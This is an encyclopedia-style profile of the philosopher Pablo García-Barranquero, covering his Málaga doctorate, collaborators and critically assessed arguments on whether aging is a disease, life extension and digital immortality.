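# Pablo García-Barranquero: career and views on aging, transhumanism and artificial intelligence

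## Training, academic posts and work with Antonio Diéguez

Pablo García-Barranquero is a Spanish philosopher who writes mainly about aging, and in particular about whether medicine should treat it. He took his doctorate at the University of Málaga in 2020, and as of 2024 he belonged to one research group there and another at the University of Granada. His work falls between the philosophy of medicine and bioethics, with a smaller branch on artificial intelligence. (Spanish university records mostly print his surname without the hyphen.)

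Much of this work addresses a dispute over life extension. The dispute concerns biological aging, the decline of body and mind over time, rather than chronological aging, the passing of years. García-Barranquero's doctoral thesis, *Is Aging a Disease?* (2020), describes two sides. Bioconservatives, such as the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the bioethicist Leon Kass, believe that biotechnology should not alter basic features of human life such as aging and mortality. They regard aging as natural and think mortality gives life its meaning, so that any attempt to overcome it would dehumanize us. Transhumanists, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, want technology to carry human beings beyond their biological limits, including aging and death. They see aging as a disease that medicine could cure, and would count living forever as the best possible outcome. The thesis presents both camps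 in their most committed form, which leaves a wide range of positions between them. García-Barranquero wants a position between doing nothing about aging and abolishing death, and he suspects that most people already hold one without knowing it.

### The doctorate

The thesis is subtitled *The Philosophical Debate between Bioconservatives and Transhumanists on Life Extension*. García-Barranquero wrote it in English, with a long Spanish summary, for Málaga's doctoral programme in Advanced Studies in the Humanities. Antonio Diéguez, professor of logic and philosophy of science at Málaga, was his primary supervisor. Andrés Moya, professor of genetics at the University of Valencia, was his secondary supervisor and helped with the biology. A geneticist made sense as a supervisor because the thesis relies on laboratory research throughout, and García-Barranquero had doubted early on whether a philosopher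 could handle such a scientific topic.

García-Barranquero defended *Is Aging a Disease?* on 12 June 2020. Maël Lemoine, a philosopher of medicine, chaired the panel, and Francisco Lara of Granada was its secretary. The other member was Arantza Etxeberria, who has written on autonomy in illness. Lemoine and Lara had already read earlier versions of the chapter on the concept of disease.

The thesis has four main chapters, which can be read separately, on whether aging is a disease, treatments for aging, life extension and digital immortality. García-Barranquero describes his work as purely conceptual. He follows a 2019 article by Lucie Laplane and colleagues on why science needs philosophy, which gives philosophers four jobs: clarifying scientific concepts, criticizing assumptions and methods, proposing new concepts or theories, and encouraging dialogue among the sciences and with the public.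 For example, he asks what researchers mean when they call aging a disease, and assesses proposed interventions such as lengthening telomeres (the caps at the ends of chromosomes). He calls his approach naturalistic, meaning that he backs his claims with scientific studies where he can. He admits that the chapter on immortality is an exception, in which he uses his imagination because he thinks the scenario is impossible.

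García-Barranquero made three research stays as a doctoral student. He spent three months at Victoria University of Wellington under Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who argues against radical human enhancement. He was then still unsure what the thesis was for. Agar encouraged him to work with stories and thought experiments, and the thesis has several, including one about an imaginary "Peter Pan drug". At the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, he worked in the Department of Social Medicine with Eric Juengst, who had published on anti-aging medicine and human enhancement in 2003 and wanted to return to the subject after almost fifteen years. García-Barranquero counts Juengst among his mentors.

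His stay in Madrid was probably the most important influence on the thesis. At UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, he worked under Cristian Saborido, a philosopher of medicine, when, by his own account, he had lost his direction. Saborido directed him to the concept of disease and the established literature on it. In 2022 the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy* published their paper on whether aging is a disease, and the thesis's second chapter is an extended version of it. García-Barranquero calls this question the main one of his project and writes that Saborido taught him everything he knows about the concept of disease. Diéguez supervised the thesis and shaped much of its attitude to transhumanism, but Saborido contributed at least as much as he did to its central argument about medicine.

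García-Barranquero began publishing well before he defended his thesis. The Universidad de Granada's research portal lists a six-page piece on synthetic life, published in 2015 in a Colombian journal of the philosophy of science, and a 2016 article on the ideas of Aubrey de Grey, the biogerontologist (a researcher in the biology of aging) whose work heavily influenced the thesis. The university's profile of García-Barranquero lists his Málaga doctorate but no first degree or master's.

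### Posts and research groups

García-Barranquero's exact post since his doctorate is unclear. The annual reports of Málaga's philosophy department for 2022, 2023 and 2024 include him in their lists of groups as a researcher (*investigador*), without giving a rank or contract. Granada's portal places him at Málaga but gives him a Granada research address. The latest group membership these sources document is from 2024.

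His research group at Málaga is Cognitive Sciences, which has the code HUM-264 in Andalusia's regional research plan and has received funds from the regional government since 1989. According to the Universidad de Málaga's *Memoria de actividades* (2022), the logician Alfredo Burrieza led the group that year and Diéguez was an ordinary member. The *Memoria de actividades* (2023) lists Diéguez, García-Barranquero's former supervisor, as its leader. The only other members that year were Pedro Chamizo Domínguez and Claudia Fernández-Fernández, and the *Memoria de actividades* (2024) lists the same four people.

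Francisco Lara leads the Granada group, which works on the ethics and philosophy of technology. García-Barranquero's tie to it goes back to his student years. He never made a formal research stay at Granada, but he recalls that Lara's team treated him like one of its own doctoral students from the start, and by 2020 he was calling it his research group. He credits his conversations there with much of his interest in bioethics. He has also written three papers with members of the Universidad de Granada's *Filosofía I* department, one from 2021 on enhancement as a goal of medicine and two on whether aging is undesirable.

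He has joined several funded projects through these groups and his former hosts. The department reported three projects for him in 2022, all on artificial intelligence and two of them under Lara. The 2023 list had four projects, two of them on artificial intelligence. Saborido had brought him into the third, a project at UNED on norms and mechanisms in the biological and biomedical sciences, which ran until August 2025. The fourth was Víctor Luque Martín's project on causation in evolutionary biology, with funding from the Valencian regional government. The Universidad de Málaga's report for 2024 lists all four again.

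He also wrote book chapters with two other people from his doctoral years, one on sex robots with Agar and one on the idea of a vaccine against aging with Christopher Wareham, who had commented on his thesis. In recent years he has worked most often with Joan Llorca Albareda and Gonzalo Díaz-Cobacho. In 2023 the three gave talks in Córdoba, Salamanca and Toronto arguing that biological aging is undesirable. Llorca Albareda co-wrote all four journal articles that the department credits to García-Barranquero for 2024, and Díaz-Cobacho co-wrote two of them. That year García-Barranquero also spoke in Valencia, Kraków, Montreal, Doha, Granada and Sofia, several times on "Old by obsolescence", a paper about aging in a digital society.

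### What he took from Diéguez

Diéguez published *Transhumanismo*, a critical study of the movement, in 2017. García-Barranquero presents the final part of his thesis as a continuation of that book, at least on some philosophical points, and devotes its last section to Diéguez's influence on him. He most admires Diéguez's habit of distrust. He says, roughly, that Diéguez responds to the transhumanists' promises by asking for more serious ideas before he will start to believe them.

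This distrust has a practical reason. He argues that transhumanists draw attention away from the modest results of biogerontologists by announcing things far more exciting than any laboratory can report, such as the "death of death". He adds that they recruit enthusiastic followers to whom they will have nothing to give. He offers no data for the claim about public attention, and the thesis does not consider that talk of immortality might just as well bring money and interest to research on aging.

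He then names four principles that he shares with Diéguez: judge each case separately, put common sense before personal interests, put the goals of a population before individual achievements, and rely on scientific and technological evidence. He lists them without defending them, but they seem to guide other parts of the thesis. The preference for populations is the easiest to see, since García-Barranquero wants most people to stay healthy for longer and cares little whether anyone beats the record of Jeanne Calment, who lived for 122 years and 164 days. Because he relies on evidence, he separates research on aging, which has some support from experiments on other organisms, from mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. He also thinks philosophers should explain case by case why medicine has stopped calling certain conditions diseases.

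Common sense is the exception, because García-Barranquero hardly applies it. The closest he comes is his complaint, for which he cites Diéguez, that transhumanists present a private wish for immortality as everyone's and should write "I" where they write "we". That complaint is fair, but most people also consider it common sense that aging is normal and inevitable. García-Barranquero observes this himself, yet he wants medicine to treat aging as a disease. He cannot reasonably rely on common sense about immortality and reject it about aging without explaining why.

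García-Barranquero also calls Diéguez's approach "preventive" because it puts certain values, including our conception of human beings and their bodies, ahead of any technological development, however desirable. This is where Diéguez comes closest to the bioconservatives, but he differs from them because he does not think aging is worth protecting.

García-Barranquero says that Diéguez taught him much of what he knows, though they did not always share a philosophical approach, and he sees nothing wrong with that. Diéguez also supported his decision to omit the usual literature review chapter, on the grounds that thorough reviews already existed. The two differ in part over the passage of *Transhumanismo* that most inspired García-Barranquero. In it, Diéguez remarks that he knows nobody who would refuse to live past 100, or perhaps 150, in good condition, then asks whether anyone can form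 an informed judgment about living for ten thousand or ten million years. García-Barranquero shares the doubt about immortality but qualifies the opening remark. He replies that whether people want to live longer depends on their circumstances, including whether those they love will live longer too. He would accept an indefinite life, one without aging that can still end by accident or by choice, even if it continued almost without limit. Diéguez's doubts about our ability to judge such long spans also apply to that life, and the freedom to end it only partly answers them.

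The department's reports for 2022 to 2024 contain two joint publications, both with Diéguez as first author:

- "El doble efecto de la pandemia en el discurso transhumanista", an article on the pandemic and transhumanist discourse, in the journal *Recerca* (2022).
- "The Singularity, Superintelligent Machines, and Mind Uploading: The Technological Future?", a chapter in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a volume that Lara edited with Jan Deckers.

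Neither has the medical treatment of aging as its main subject. On that he has mostly written alone or with other people.

### The debt to Aubrey de Grey

García-Barranquero also calls the thesis "a philosophical continuation" of the work of de Grey, a less cautious influence, and above all of *Ending Aging*, the 2007 book de Grey wrote with Michael Rae. De Grey holds that science can arrest aging and extend life almost indefinitely, and that the first person who will live to 1,000 has already been born. He treats aging as a moral emergency because of the suffering it causes. García-Barranquero shares this sense of urgency and the idea that researchers should target the damage underlying the diseases of old age instead of tackling each disease separately.

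García-Barranquero does not adopt de Grey's timetable. He describes himself as quite moderate about how long people will live, and attributes their disagreement to different degrees of optimism about science. In his view, researchers who seek an outright cure for aging are more optimistic than he is but still doing science, whereas Kurzweil's proposals are wholly speculative. He can therefore claim both de Grey and the sceptical Diéguez as predecessors without obvious contradiction.

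García-Barranquero quotes with approval de Grey's remark that whether aging is a disease depends on how both terms are defined, and that nobody agrees on either definition. But he thinks de Grey left the philosophical work unfinished, because de Grey never enters the debate about what a disease is. The chapter García-Barranquero developed with Saborido takes up that debate.

García-Barranquero and de Grey both want people to live longer only if they stay well, but they differ more on the aims of research than is apparent from the thesis. García-Barranquero wants science to pursue years of good health, and to treat extra years of life as a welcome side effect at best. In support, he quotes a 2008 article in which de Grey attacks the "Tithonus error", the assumption that a longer life must mean a longer decline (Tithonus, in Greek myth, received eternal life without eternal youth). But in the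 same passage de Grey advises making lifespan the explicit goal, because half a century of the more obvious approach had failed to correct the error. In 2022, García-Barranquero and Marta Bertolaso published an article in the journal *Theoria* on the key assumptions of de Grey's programme and its picture of aging as something to repair, like a fault in a machine.

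## Whether aging is a disease and whether it should be treated

García-Barranquero's main question already had three well-known answers. Leonard Hayflick, a biologist of aging, says that aging is not a disease because he considers it natural. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan says that it is one because it damages how the body works. Daniel Callahan and Eva Topinkova, writing in 1998, thought that aging is not a disease but medicine should treat it as if it were. All four want doctors to address the ills of old age. They disagree about whether to call aging a disease and whether medicine should target the aging process itself or only the diseases that come with it.

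### Three answers

Hayflick argues that aging is too widespread to be a disease. He wrote in 2007 that age changes occur in every multicellular animal that reaches a fixed size at maturity, and that they appear in all members of a species, but only after reproductive age. They appear even in captive animals whose wild ancestors, for thousands or millions of years, had probably died before they could age. Evolutionary theory seems to support him. Natural selection has little influence on what happens to an animal after it has reproduced, so harmful mutations that act late in life accumulate, and genes that help the young can spread even if they hurt the old. On this view, aging is how organisms normally work past a certain age, whereas a disease is a departure from the normal. Hayflick still wants strokes and cancer treated in old people, but he thinks medicine cannot treat aging.

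Caplan draws the opposite conclusion from similar biology. Tooth decay is universal and infections are unavoidable, yet both count as diseases. If decline in old age is only a by-product of selection for early reproduction, it has no function, and its evolutionary history is no reason to call it healthy. *How can aging be thought of as anything other than a disease?* (Caplan, 2017) calls the changes of aging "manifestly dysfunctional", unlike those of growth and sexual maturation. García-Barranquero agrees with the conclusion but objects that Caplan has no developed definition of disease.

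Callahan and Topinkova avoid defining disease and ask what medicine would gain by treating aging "as if" it were one. García-Barranquero argues that calling aging a disease would secure it a place on the medical agenda. Doctors already treat many conditions that are not diseases, as in cosmetic surgery, but he replies that medicine treats only some of these, whereas it treats all diseases. He also objects that "as if" makes sense only if Callahan and Topinkova already know that aging is not really a disease, so they must be relying on a definition they never state.

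### The pragmatist account

Philosophers of medicine have two standard ways of defining disease, and García-Barranquero finds neither satisfactory. Christopher Boorse, the leading naturalist, defines it as bodily functioning below what is statistically normal for an organism's species, sex and age. By this definition, an 80-year-old whose body functions normally for that age is healthy, so aging could never count as a disease. Normativists such as Lennart Nordenfelt say that diseases are conditions we want to avoid. That is too broad, because we also want to avoid being unemployed or unloved, and neither is a disease.

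García-Barranquero and Saborido argued in their 2022 article that a pragmatist approach does better. In his thesis, García-Barranquero develops this approach from the work of Bjørn Hofmann, who holds that technology shapes what counts as a disease by supplying the signs and measurements doctors use to recognize one and by determining what they do about it. In this sense medicine "invents" diseases. García-Barranquero turns this into the rule that whatever medicine conceptualizes as a disease is a disease. The rule does not cover everything doctors do, since they deliver babies without regarding pregnancy as an illness.

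He also draws on Rachel Cooper, who calls a condition a disease if it is bad to have, if we consider those who have it unlucky, and if medicine could potentially treat it. He welcomes the third criterion because it makes disease depend on what medicine can do. The bad-luck criterion is awkward for his argument, since it is hard to call people unlucky for something that happens to everyone who lives long enough. He notes that Cooper's definition is stricter than Hofmann's but never explains how aging would meet it.

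To explain how a concept can legitimately come to cover something new, he uses a theory by the philosopher Ingo Brigandt. According to Brigandt, a scientific concept has three components: what it refers to, the inferences it supports, and the goal scientists pursue by using it. When two researchers independently identified the bacterium behind plague at the end of the nineteenth century, the word "plague" began to support new inferences about causes. Goals can also change, as when classical geneticists used the concept of a gene to predict patterns of inheritance and molecular biologists later used it to explain how genes bring about their molecular products. A concept may properly change what it refers to if its inferences have changed for good reasons, and the goal determines which reasons are good.

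García-Barranquero thinks all three components of "aging" have changed. Biologists once used the word for a natural and inevitable decline, but now use it for particular cellular processes, which Carlos López-Otín and colleagues grouped in 2013 into nine "hallmarks", such as shortened telomeres and exhausted stem cells. Their goal is now to find out how to intervene. He concludes that this concept of aging serves the same purposes as medicine's concept of disease, because it helps researchers investigate causes, make inferences and develop techniques.

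This is better evidence that the concept of aging has changed than that aging has become a disease. By his own rule, whether aging is a disease depends on how medicine treats it. He admits that doctors do not normally treat it as one and that medical textbooks give it little space. He ends the chapter by saying that treating aging as a disease would make it one, but that people can still debate whether they want to. He mentions the risk of stigmatizing a large part of the population and the upheaval in health spending. The pragmatist account removes an obstacle to calling aging a disease, but the reasons for doing so are still the practical benefits that Callahan and Topinkova had in mind.

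The argument also depends heavily on the hallmarks, which he has since revisited. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists his 2026 article in *Ageing Research Reviews*, "The Hallmarks of aging: Paradigms and scientific progress". The directory omits co-authors, so he may not have written it alone. The article examines whether the framework is a scientific paradigm, a question associated with the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, and whether it has produced genuine progress. If the hallmarks were only a convenient way to organize findings, he would have less reason to say that biologists have changed what "aging" refers to.

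### Circularity and discarded diagnoses

Defining a disease as whatever medicine treats as a disease is circular. García-Barranquero never addresses this objection by name, but he has a partial answer. Doctors cannot make something a useful disease category by decree, because the category has to help them find causes, make predictions and design treatments. These goals give the concept some content of its own, but they also fit pregnancy, which researchers study and develop techniques for. To exclude pregnancy, he needs a further goal that he mentions only briefly, which is to explain the biological processes that cause suffering and incapacity. This criterion is sensible, but it is close to Caplan's idea of dysfunction, and it determines much of what García-Barranquero says medical practice determines.

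García-Barranquero accepts that the concept of disease once covered homosexuality, left-handedness and drapetomania, a diagnosis for enslaved people's desire to escape their masters. He says these stopped counting as diseases when medicine abandoned the goal of correcting departures from social norms. He attributes this change to the moral condemnation of slavery and the movement for gay rights as well as to better science.

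This explains how the diagnosis disappeared, but most of us also want to say that the doctors who made it were wrong at the time. García-Barranquero can say that the diagnosis fails by medicine's current goals, but medical practice gives him no reason to prefer those goals to the old ones, since drapetomania presumably served slaveholders' purposes well. The objection has to come from morality. He acknowledges that moral change influences medicine, but gives it no place in the definition.

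He is also inconsistent about the past. He writes that epilepsy and obesity were already diseases by our current conception before anyone considered them diseases. Yet he says in a footnote that cancer, which scientists have found in very old fossils, did not "exist" as a disease in the Jurassic. The first way of talking serves him better, because by current standards drapetomania was never a disease.

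### Treatment without a cure

Drawing on the biogerontologist David Gems, García-Barranquero distinguishes an anti-aging treatment from a cure. Like de Grey, Gems wants medicine to target the underlying damage. He compares treating one disease at a time to fighting the Hydra, which grew two heads for each one that Heracles cut off, because a man who survives prostate cancer may soon return with dementia. García-Barranquero would consider an anti-aging treatment successful if it delayed a considerable number of age-related diseases, shortened them or made them less harmful. A cure, by his definition, always works and leaves nothing to treat, so a cure for aging would have to repair every kind of damage.

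He sets the bar low because he wants work on treatments for people to begin before anyone can promise much. He cites chemotherapy as a precedent. In 1942 doctors gave nitrogen mustard, a relative of mustard gas, to a man whose tumour would otherwise have suffocated him, and the tumour disappeared. Later patients often gained only a short reprieve, and the drugs were highly toxic, but researchers kept improving them. For aging, he points to María Blasco's work, in which mice with unusually long telomeres lived 13% longer on average and were leaner and healthier. He does not discuss a weakness in the comparison with chemotherapy. The man in 1942 was dying and had little to lose, whereas a preventive treatment for aging would go to healthy people, who could reasonably insist on far better evidence of safety.

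García-Barranquero is much less enthusiastic about attempts to cure aging. The best known is de Grey's programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). In the 2022 article, he and Bertolaso set out its main claims, including that reversing all molecular damage would make rejuvenation possible. An anti-aging treatment, however, could help people while leaving most of the damage in place. In his thesis, García-Barranquero compares de Grey's "crusade against aging" to the war on cancer that Richard Nixon declared in 1971. He thinks both men were wrong to expect a cure by a certain date, when the real progress against cancer has come from treatments.

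García-Barranquero also uses this distinction to answer Kass, who fears that biotechnology will give us "ageless bodies". Kass sees old age as the last stage of a journey that would be incomplete without it, and he worries about what would happen to families if parents and children were biologically alike. García-Barranquero grants that these concerns are reasonable if the goal is a cure, but Kass mistakes this most extreme goal for that of the whole field. Most of what García-Barranquero defends would only slow aging, so people would still grow old and die, but in better health.

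That is a fair description of the research but a less convincing reassurance, because García-Barranquero also wants treatments to become more and more effective, and he allows that the two lines of research may overlap. Kass could reply that he is worried about what the research will lead to. García-Barranquero's supporting scheme also contains a slip. He borrows three possible outcomes of research from Eric Juengst and colleagues: compressed morbidity (a shorter period of illness before death), decelerated aging and arrested aging. He equates the first with medicine's traditional practice of treating diseases separately, but the passage he quotes from Juengst describes compressed morbidity as intervening in the underlying processes of aging "rather than to attack them piecemeal", which is much closer to what García-Barranquero himself wants.

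### Calment's record and the Peter Pan drug

Other authors had looked for a middle way by dividing life extension into a weak and a strong form. In Harry Moody's 2001 version, weak extension would raise average life expectancy from 76 to 100 and leave the maximum at about 120. Strong extension would raise the average to 200 and the maximum to about 240. Jayne Lucke and Wayne Hall proposed a similar division in 2006. The boundary falls roughly at Calment's record age of 122. García-Barranquero rejects the division in his thesis and again in *Beyond the weak and strong life extension division* (2022), a single-author paper in *Arbor*.

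One objection is that Calment's age is a record and nobody has shown it to be a limit. She may have died of something accidental, such as an infection. García-Barranquero therefore distinguishes the longest life on record from the longest life theoretically possible, and calls the gap "potential additional life". Nobody knows how large the gap is. One team argued in 2016 that human lifespans had levelled off at about 115 years, and critics replied that the data allowed for further increases. He compares the question to sprinting. Someone may well beat Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds for 100 metres, but that does not mean people will one day run at 37 metres per second like the comic-book hero the Flash.

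A defender of the division could reply that every boundary is a little arbitrary. García-Barranquero's other objection is better, which is that the division goes by how long people live and ignores their health. Someone who reached 123 after decades of ordinary decline would count as a case of strong extension, but a whole population living vigorously to 120 would not. In an early conference abstract, *Old ideas from a new philosophical model*, he had already asked whether a life of 120 years in unchanging physical and mental condition could really count as moderate extension.

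García-Barranquero illustrates the point with a "Peter Pan drug", a pill that stops aging for as long as you take it. You might keep a young adult's vigour until you stop taking it at 80, then age normally and die at 120. You would not live as long as Calment, who declined much as her contemporaries did, but most people would surely prefer your life to hers. In his example, anyone who wants the pill can get it. He would even accept some stagnation in life expectancy if it meant fewer years of frailty.

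The example supports little more than a preference for health over two extra years. A life of 120 years is several decades longer than most people can expect now, so the pill adds length as well as health, and we may want it for both. A better test would compare a short healthy life with a much longer one that includes some frailty, and people would probably disagree about which to choose. García-Barranquero goes further than his example supports when he says that a longer life is not worth living if it is not healthy. Many people with serious illnesses would say otherwise about their own lives, and he holds elsewhere that the wish to go on living depends on each person's circumstances.

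The drug also weakens his reply to Kass. He had assured Kass that treating aging would not keep us in the condition of our twenties until death. The drug comes close to doing that by giving its users an ageless body for decades, and he presents it as a desirable goal.

### Is biological aging undesirable?

Three years after his thesis, García-Barranquero took a more direct approach in *Is Ageing Undesirable?* (2023). He, Llorca Albareda and Díaz-Cobacho consider what we would lose if medicine could reduce or even eliminate aging. They leave aside death and the effects on society. They avoid calling aging "bad" because they fear the word would encourage contempt for old people, and prefer "undesirable", which refers to how people experience the effects of aging.

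Their argument depends on separating biological from chronological aging. The paradox of ageing, as they call it, is that people say aging brings both illness and valuable things. They resolve it by attributing the benefits to the passage of time and only harm to biological aging. The philosopher Christine Overall lists grandchildren, long friendships and a richer view of life among the goods of growing older, and a person could have all of these in a young body. Some of the harm is direct, such as the pain of damaged joints, and some is indirect, such as being unable to exercise or get through the day without a carer. This distinction gives them a stronger answer to Kass than the thesis had, because old age would still exist as a time of life without the decline.

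The hardest cases for García-Barranquero and his colleagues are goods that seem to depend on the decline that comes with aging. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller, for example, has argued that growing frail prepares us and those who love us for our death. They answer that attitudes to death vary between cultures, and that some young people also face it with courage. This shows that frailty is not necessary for accepting death, though it may still help. They concede in a footnote that biological aging might be useful as a means, but reply that it does great harm and that we could probably reach the same goods in other ways.

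The *Journal of Medical Ethics* printed the article in June 2024 with an objection by Joona Räsänen, a philosopher at Aarhus University, and a reply. In *When biological ageing is desirable?*, Räsänen (2023) imagines a girl called April whose biological aging stops for good when she is 10, so that she never goes through puberty or has an adult body. Räsänen argues that we would all think this unfortunate, so biological aging must sometimes be desirable. Räsänen adds that older people sleep less, which gives them more time for what they value, and that some women are relieved that menopause ends the risk of an unwanted pregnancy. Räsänen thinks each person should judge whether aging is desirable overall.

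García-Barranquero, Llorca Albareda and Díaz-Cobacho replied in *Is ageing still undesirable?* (2024). They say that the argument from April starts from a dubious conception of aging and would be morally empty even if one accepted that conception. The argument from the smaller benefits, they add, leads to an absurd conclusion. They seem to be right about April, because she misses out on growing up. In his thesis, García-Barranquero had distinguished growth and development from later degeneration and reserved the word "aging" for the degeneration.

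Menopause is a harder case because it really is part of aging. The thesis uses the loss of egg follicles as an example of a trait that helps early in life and does harm later. The authors can fairly say that one welcome effect does not make a whole process desirable, just as a broken leg is not desirable because it gets someone out of a job they dislike. But this does not answer Räsänen's final point. They chose the word "undesirable" because it depends on what people want, so they are poorly placed to correct someone who weighs everything up and prefers to age. They could accept this point and still support research, provided nobody had to take the treatment.

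"Clashing Perspectives? Two Approaches to the Desirability of Biological Aging" addresses the social questions they set aside. PhilPeople lists it as forthcoming in *Health Care Analysis*, again without co-authors. It contrasts approaches based on individual welfare with those based on social structures, and describes the two as only "allegedly" opposed. García-Barranquero had postponed these questions before. The thesis leaves out overpopulation, retirement and the fair distribution of treatments for lack of space, and in the Peter Pan example he assumes that everyone can have the pill.

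## Against digital immortality, but for some enhancement

García-Barranquero would welcome an indefinite life but rejects digital immortality, which means living forever as a mind copied into a computer. He gives his reasons in *Transhumanist Immortality* (2021), an article that grew out of a chapter of his thesis. He suspects that the fear of death makes people too ready to accept whatever alternative transhumanists offer.

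### The immortalist fallacy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave perhaps the most persuasive argument for wanting to live forever in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). García-Barranquero divides it into four steps: people normally value being alive; they therefore normally want not to die; this gives them at least an implicit wish for their lives to go on indefinitely; and so they normally want to live, potentially, forever. In support, according to a 2009 summary on the blog *Pirates and Revolutionaries*, Bostrom points out that people already use airbags, fund medical research and pay more for dangerous work.

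Kurzweil adds a way to fulfil the wish. He expects a Singularity, a moment when technological progress transforms the world beyond prediction, after which we could survive as software. The body would be disposable, and a mind would last as long as someone looked after the information.

Hauskeller calls Bostrom's reasoning the "immortalist fallacy". He says most people will say no if you ask whether they want to die, but most may also say no if you ask whether they want to live forever. The two answers look contradictory, since the only way to avoid living forever is to die. Hauskeller argues that not wanting to die does not make endless life good. If it did, we could equally argue that anyone who does not want to live forever must think life is bad.

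García-Barranquero agrees but blames the word "normally", which could mean "most of the time", "most people" or "ideally". He replaces it with "under these circumstances", a change he credits to his colleague Antonio Yuste-Ginel. A person may not want to die today, in their present health and with the people they love around them, but they cannot know what they would want in other circumstances, least of all if they were already immortal. This removes the apparent contradiction, because a person may want each day not to die that day without wanting to live forever.

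In his thesis, García-Barranquero remarks that Bostrom's argument does not need its third step. But in that step Bostrom infers a desire for an unlimited future from a desire not to die, and without it the argument makes the same unjustified inference in its conclusion.

The amendment also weakens Hauskeller's evidence, which was only a guess about what people would say. People who say they would not want to live forever are mortal too, so they are no better placed to judge immortality than those who say they would. A modest form of Bostrom's conclusion might still hold. García-Barranquero allows that not wanting to die may imply a wish to live forever under present circumstances, and Bostrom's claim, qualified by "potentially", arguably requires little more.

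### Would the upload be me?

Even if we wanted to live forever, uploading might not make it possible. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, describes one method, which would destroy the brain. Technicians would freeze it, analyse it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the data into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. García-Barranquero takes up two of Chalmers's questions, whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

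García-Barranquero says that Bostrom and Kurzweil treat the mind as a pattern of information that could run on different hardware. On this view, consciousness would be one of the mind's functions, rather like a laptop's ability to monitor itself. He objects that we hardly know what consciousness is, and that a simulation might behave just like the original person but experience nothing. Uploading would then be, as Agar puts it, only a novel way to commit suicide.

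Even if the upload were conscious, it might not be the same person. García-Barranquero says only that nothing would guarantee that a copy was me. The usual argument is that a computer could run two copies as easily as one. The copies would be two different people, so they could not both be me, and neither would have a better claim to being me than the other.

García-Barranquero does not develop either doubt very far, and neither is new to those who disagree with him. Bostrom discusses personal identity as a possible reason not to become posthuman. García-Barranquero and Diéguez acknowledge in *El doble efecto de la pandemia en el discurso transhumanista* (2022) that Chalmers, who supplied the questions, does not share the sceptics' conclusion. But even inconclusive doubts count against destroying a healthy brain, because you would be giving up a life you certainly have for one that might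 belong to someone else, or to nobody. They count for much less if you are about to die anyway.

### A life without an exit

García-Barranquero adds a third possible outcome of uploading to success and suicide. The person survives, but neither they nor the world is what they wanted, and they cannot leave. This is the "nightmare" of his title. He thinks the Singularity would affect everyone, whether they wanted it or not, and that transhumanists would find it strange for anyone to choose death after humanity had spent centuries trying to defeat it. In such a world, he says, death would be a "salvation", if it were possible at all.

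He also argues that we could not abolish death and leave the rest of life as it is. In his view, life and death depend on each other so closely that life without death would become something else, though we tend to imagine it continuing with the same sunsets and the same books for as long as we like. Transhumanists promise that this different life will be better. He asks whether it would be worth defeating death to get a life that hardly resembled ours.

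This argument shows less than he wants it to. A life without death must differ from ours in at least that respect, but it need not be unrecognizable. He would have to show that reading Dante or spending time with friends loses its value if life has no end.

His alternative is to cure aging and keep the body. Transhumanists see the body as a weakness, but he considers it a strength because it can die, whether or not we want it to. He imagines a life that he could end when he chose, free of aging and other diseases that limit what he can do. He cannot say how many more years he would want, perhaps 10 or 100, and settles on "a little more for now". He insists only that his life keep roughly the meaning it has today and that he and those around him still recognize it.

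If nobody can imagine life after the Singularity, García-Barranquero cannot know that it would be a nightmare. He says paradise and hell are equally probable, then adds that we do not know whether there are more than two possibilities. If we know that little, we cannot say the two are equally probable. When he is more careful, he says digital immortality *could* be a nightmare, which is true of almost any future we cannot foresee.

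His better argument, which requires no prediction, is that people should not irrevocably enter a life if they cannot tell whether it will be good. This would be a strong objection to compulsory immortality, but there is little sign that transhumanists want that. García-Barranquero and Diéguez themselves quote Kurzweil's promise that we will live as long as we want, which Kurzweil distinguishes from living forever. They also reprint the Transhumanist Declaration, which defends broad personal choice about life-extending therapies.

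García-Barranquero also admits that a computer virus could erase an upload, but he sets this aside to discuss immortality in its complete form. If something can erase an upload by accident, someone could presumably also erase it on request. A transhumanist who allowed this would be offering something close to García-Barranquero's indefinite life, but without the body. An upload might need someone else's permission to die, so I think García-Barranquero should worry more about who controls the hardware.

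### Levin and the limits of understanding

Susan Levin, a philosopher at Smith College, raises a similar doubt about life without aging in *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* (2024). She draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that we can know only objects of possible experience and that we experience everything, including ourselves, in time. Levin infers that we can conceive of our own existence only as finite. On her account, we can say what an ageless life would lack but not what it would be like. Transhumanists therefore cannot know that it would be better, and Kass and the philosopher Hans Jonas, who both called mortality a blessing, cannot know that it would be worse. Levin concludes that making agelessness a public priority would be irrational.

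For individuals, Levin uses L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which teaches you something you could not have learned without it and may also change what you care about. One of Paul's examples is becoming a vampire. You cannot know in advance how much you would value a vampire's life, because becoming one may change your values. She thinks the choice to become ageless is harder still, because in Paul's example you can ask friends who are already vampires, whereas nobody has yet stopped aging.

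García-Barranquero and Llorca Albareda replied in *An ageless body does not imply transhumanism* (2024). They argue that people who don't age need not be posthuman or experience time in a radically different way, so we can discuss such a life rationally. They also repeat their earlier claim that biological aging brings nothing of value, which Räsänen had disputed. Levin wants people to pursue what the philosopher Martha Nussbaum calls "internal transcendence", which means becoming better within human limits. García-Barranquero and Llorca Albareda answer that we may need anti-aging biotechnology to achieve it.

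This is a good answer to the argument from Kant. Levin uses "ageless" and "immortal" interchangeably, although she acknowledges that accidents could still kill people who did not age. But the difficulty she draws from Kant concerns infinite time. Someone who reaches 130 without aging and then dies in a car crash has lived a finite life, and Levin accepts that we can understand a longer finite life.

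The argument from Paul is harder to answer in this way, because it applies even to choosing a career and does not depend on infinity. Levin could also agree that people who want ageless bodies need not be transhumanists. In a companion article, Levin (2024) traces the wish to eliminate aging to wider cultural attitudes, including perfectionism and a refusal to accept vulnerability, and argues that we should contest these attitudes.

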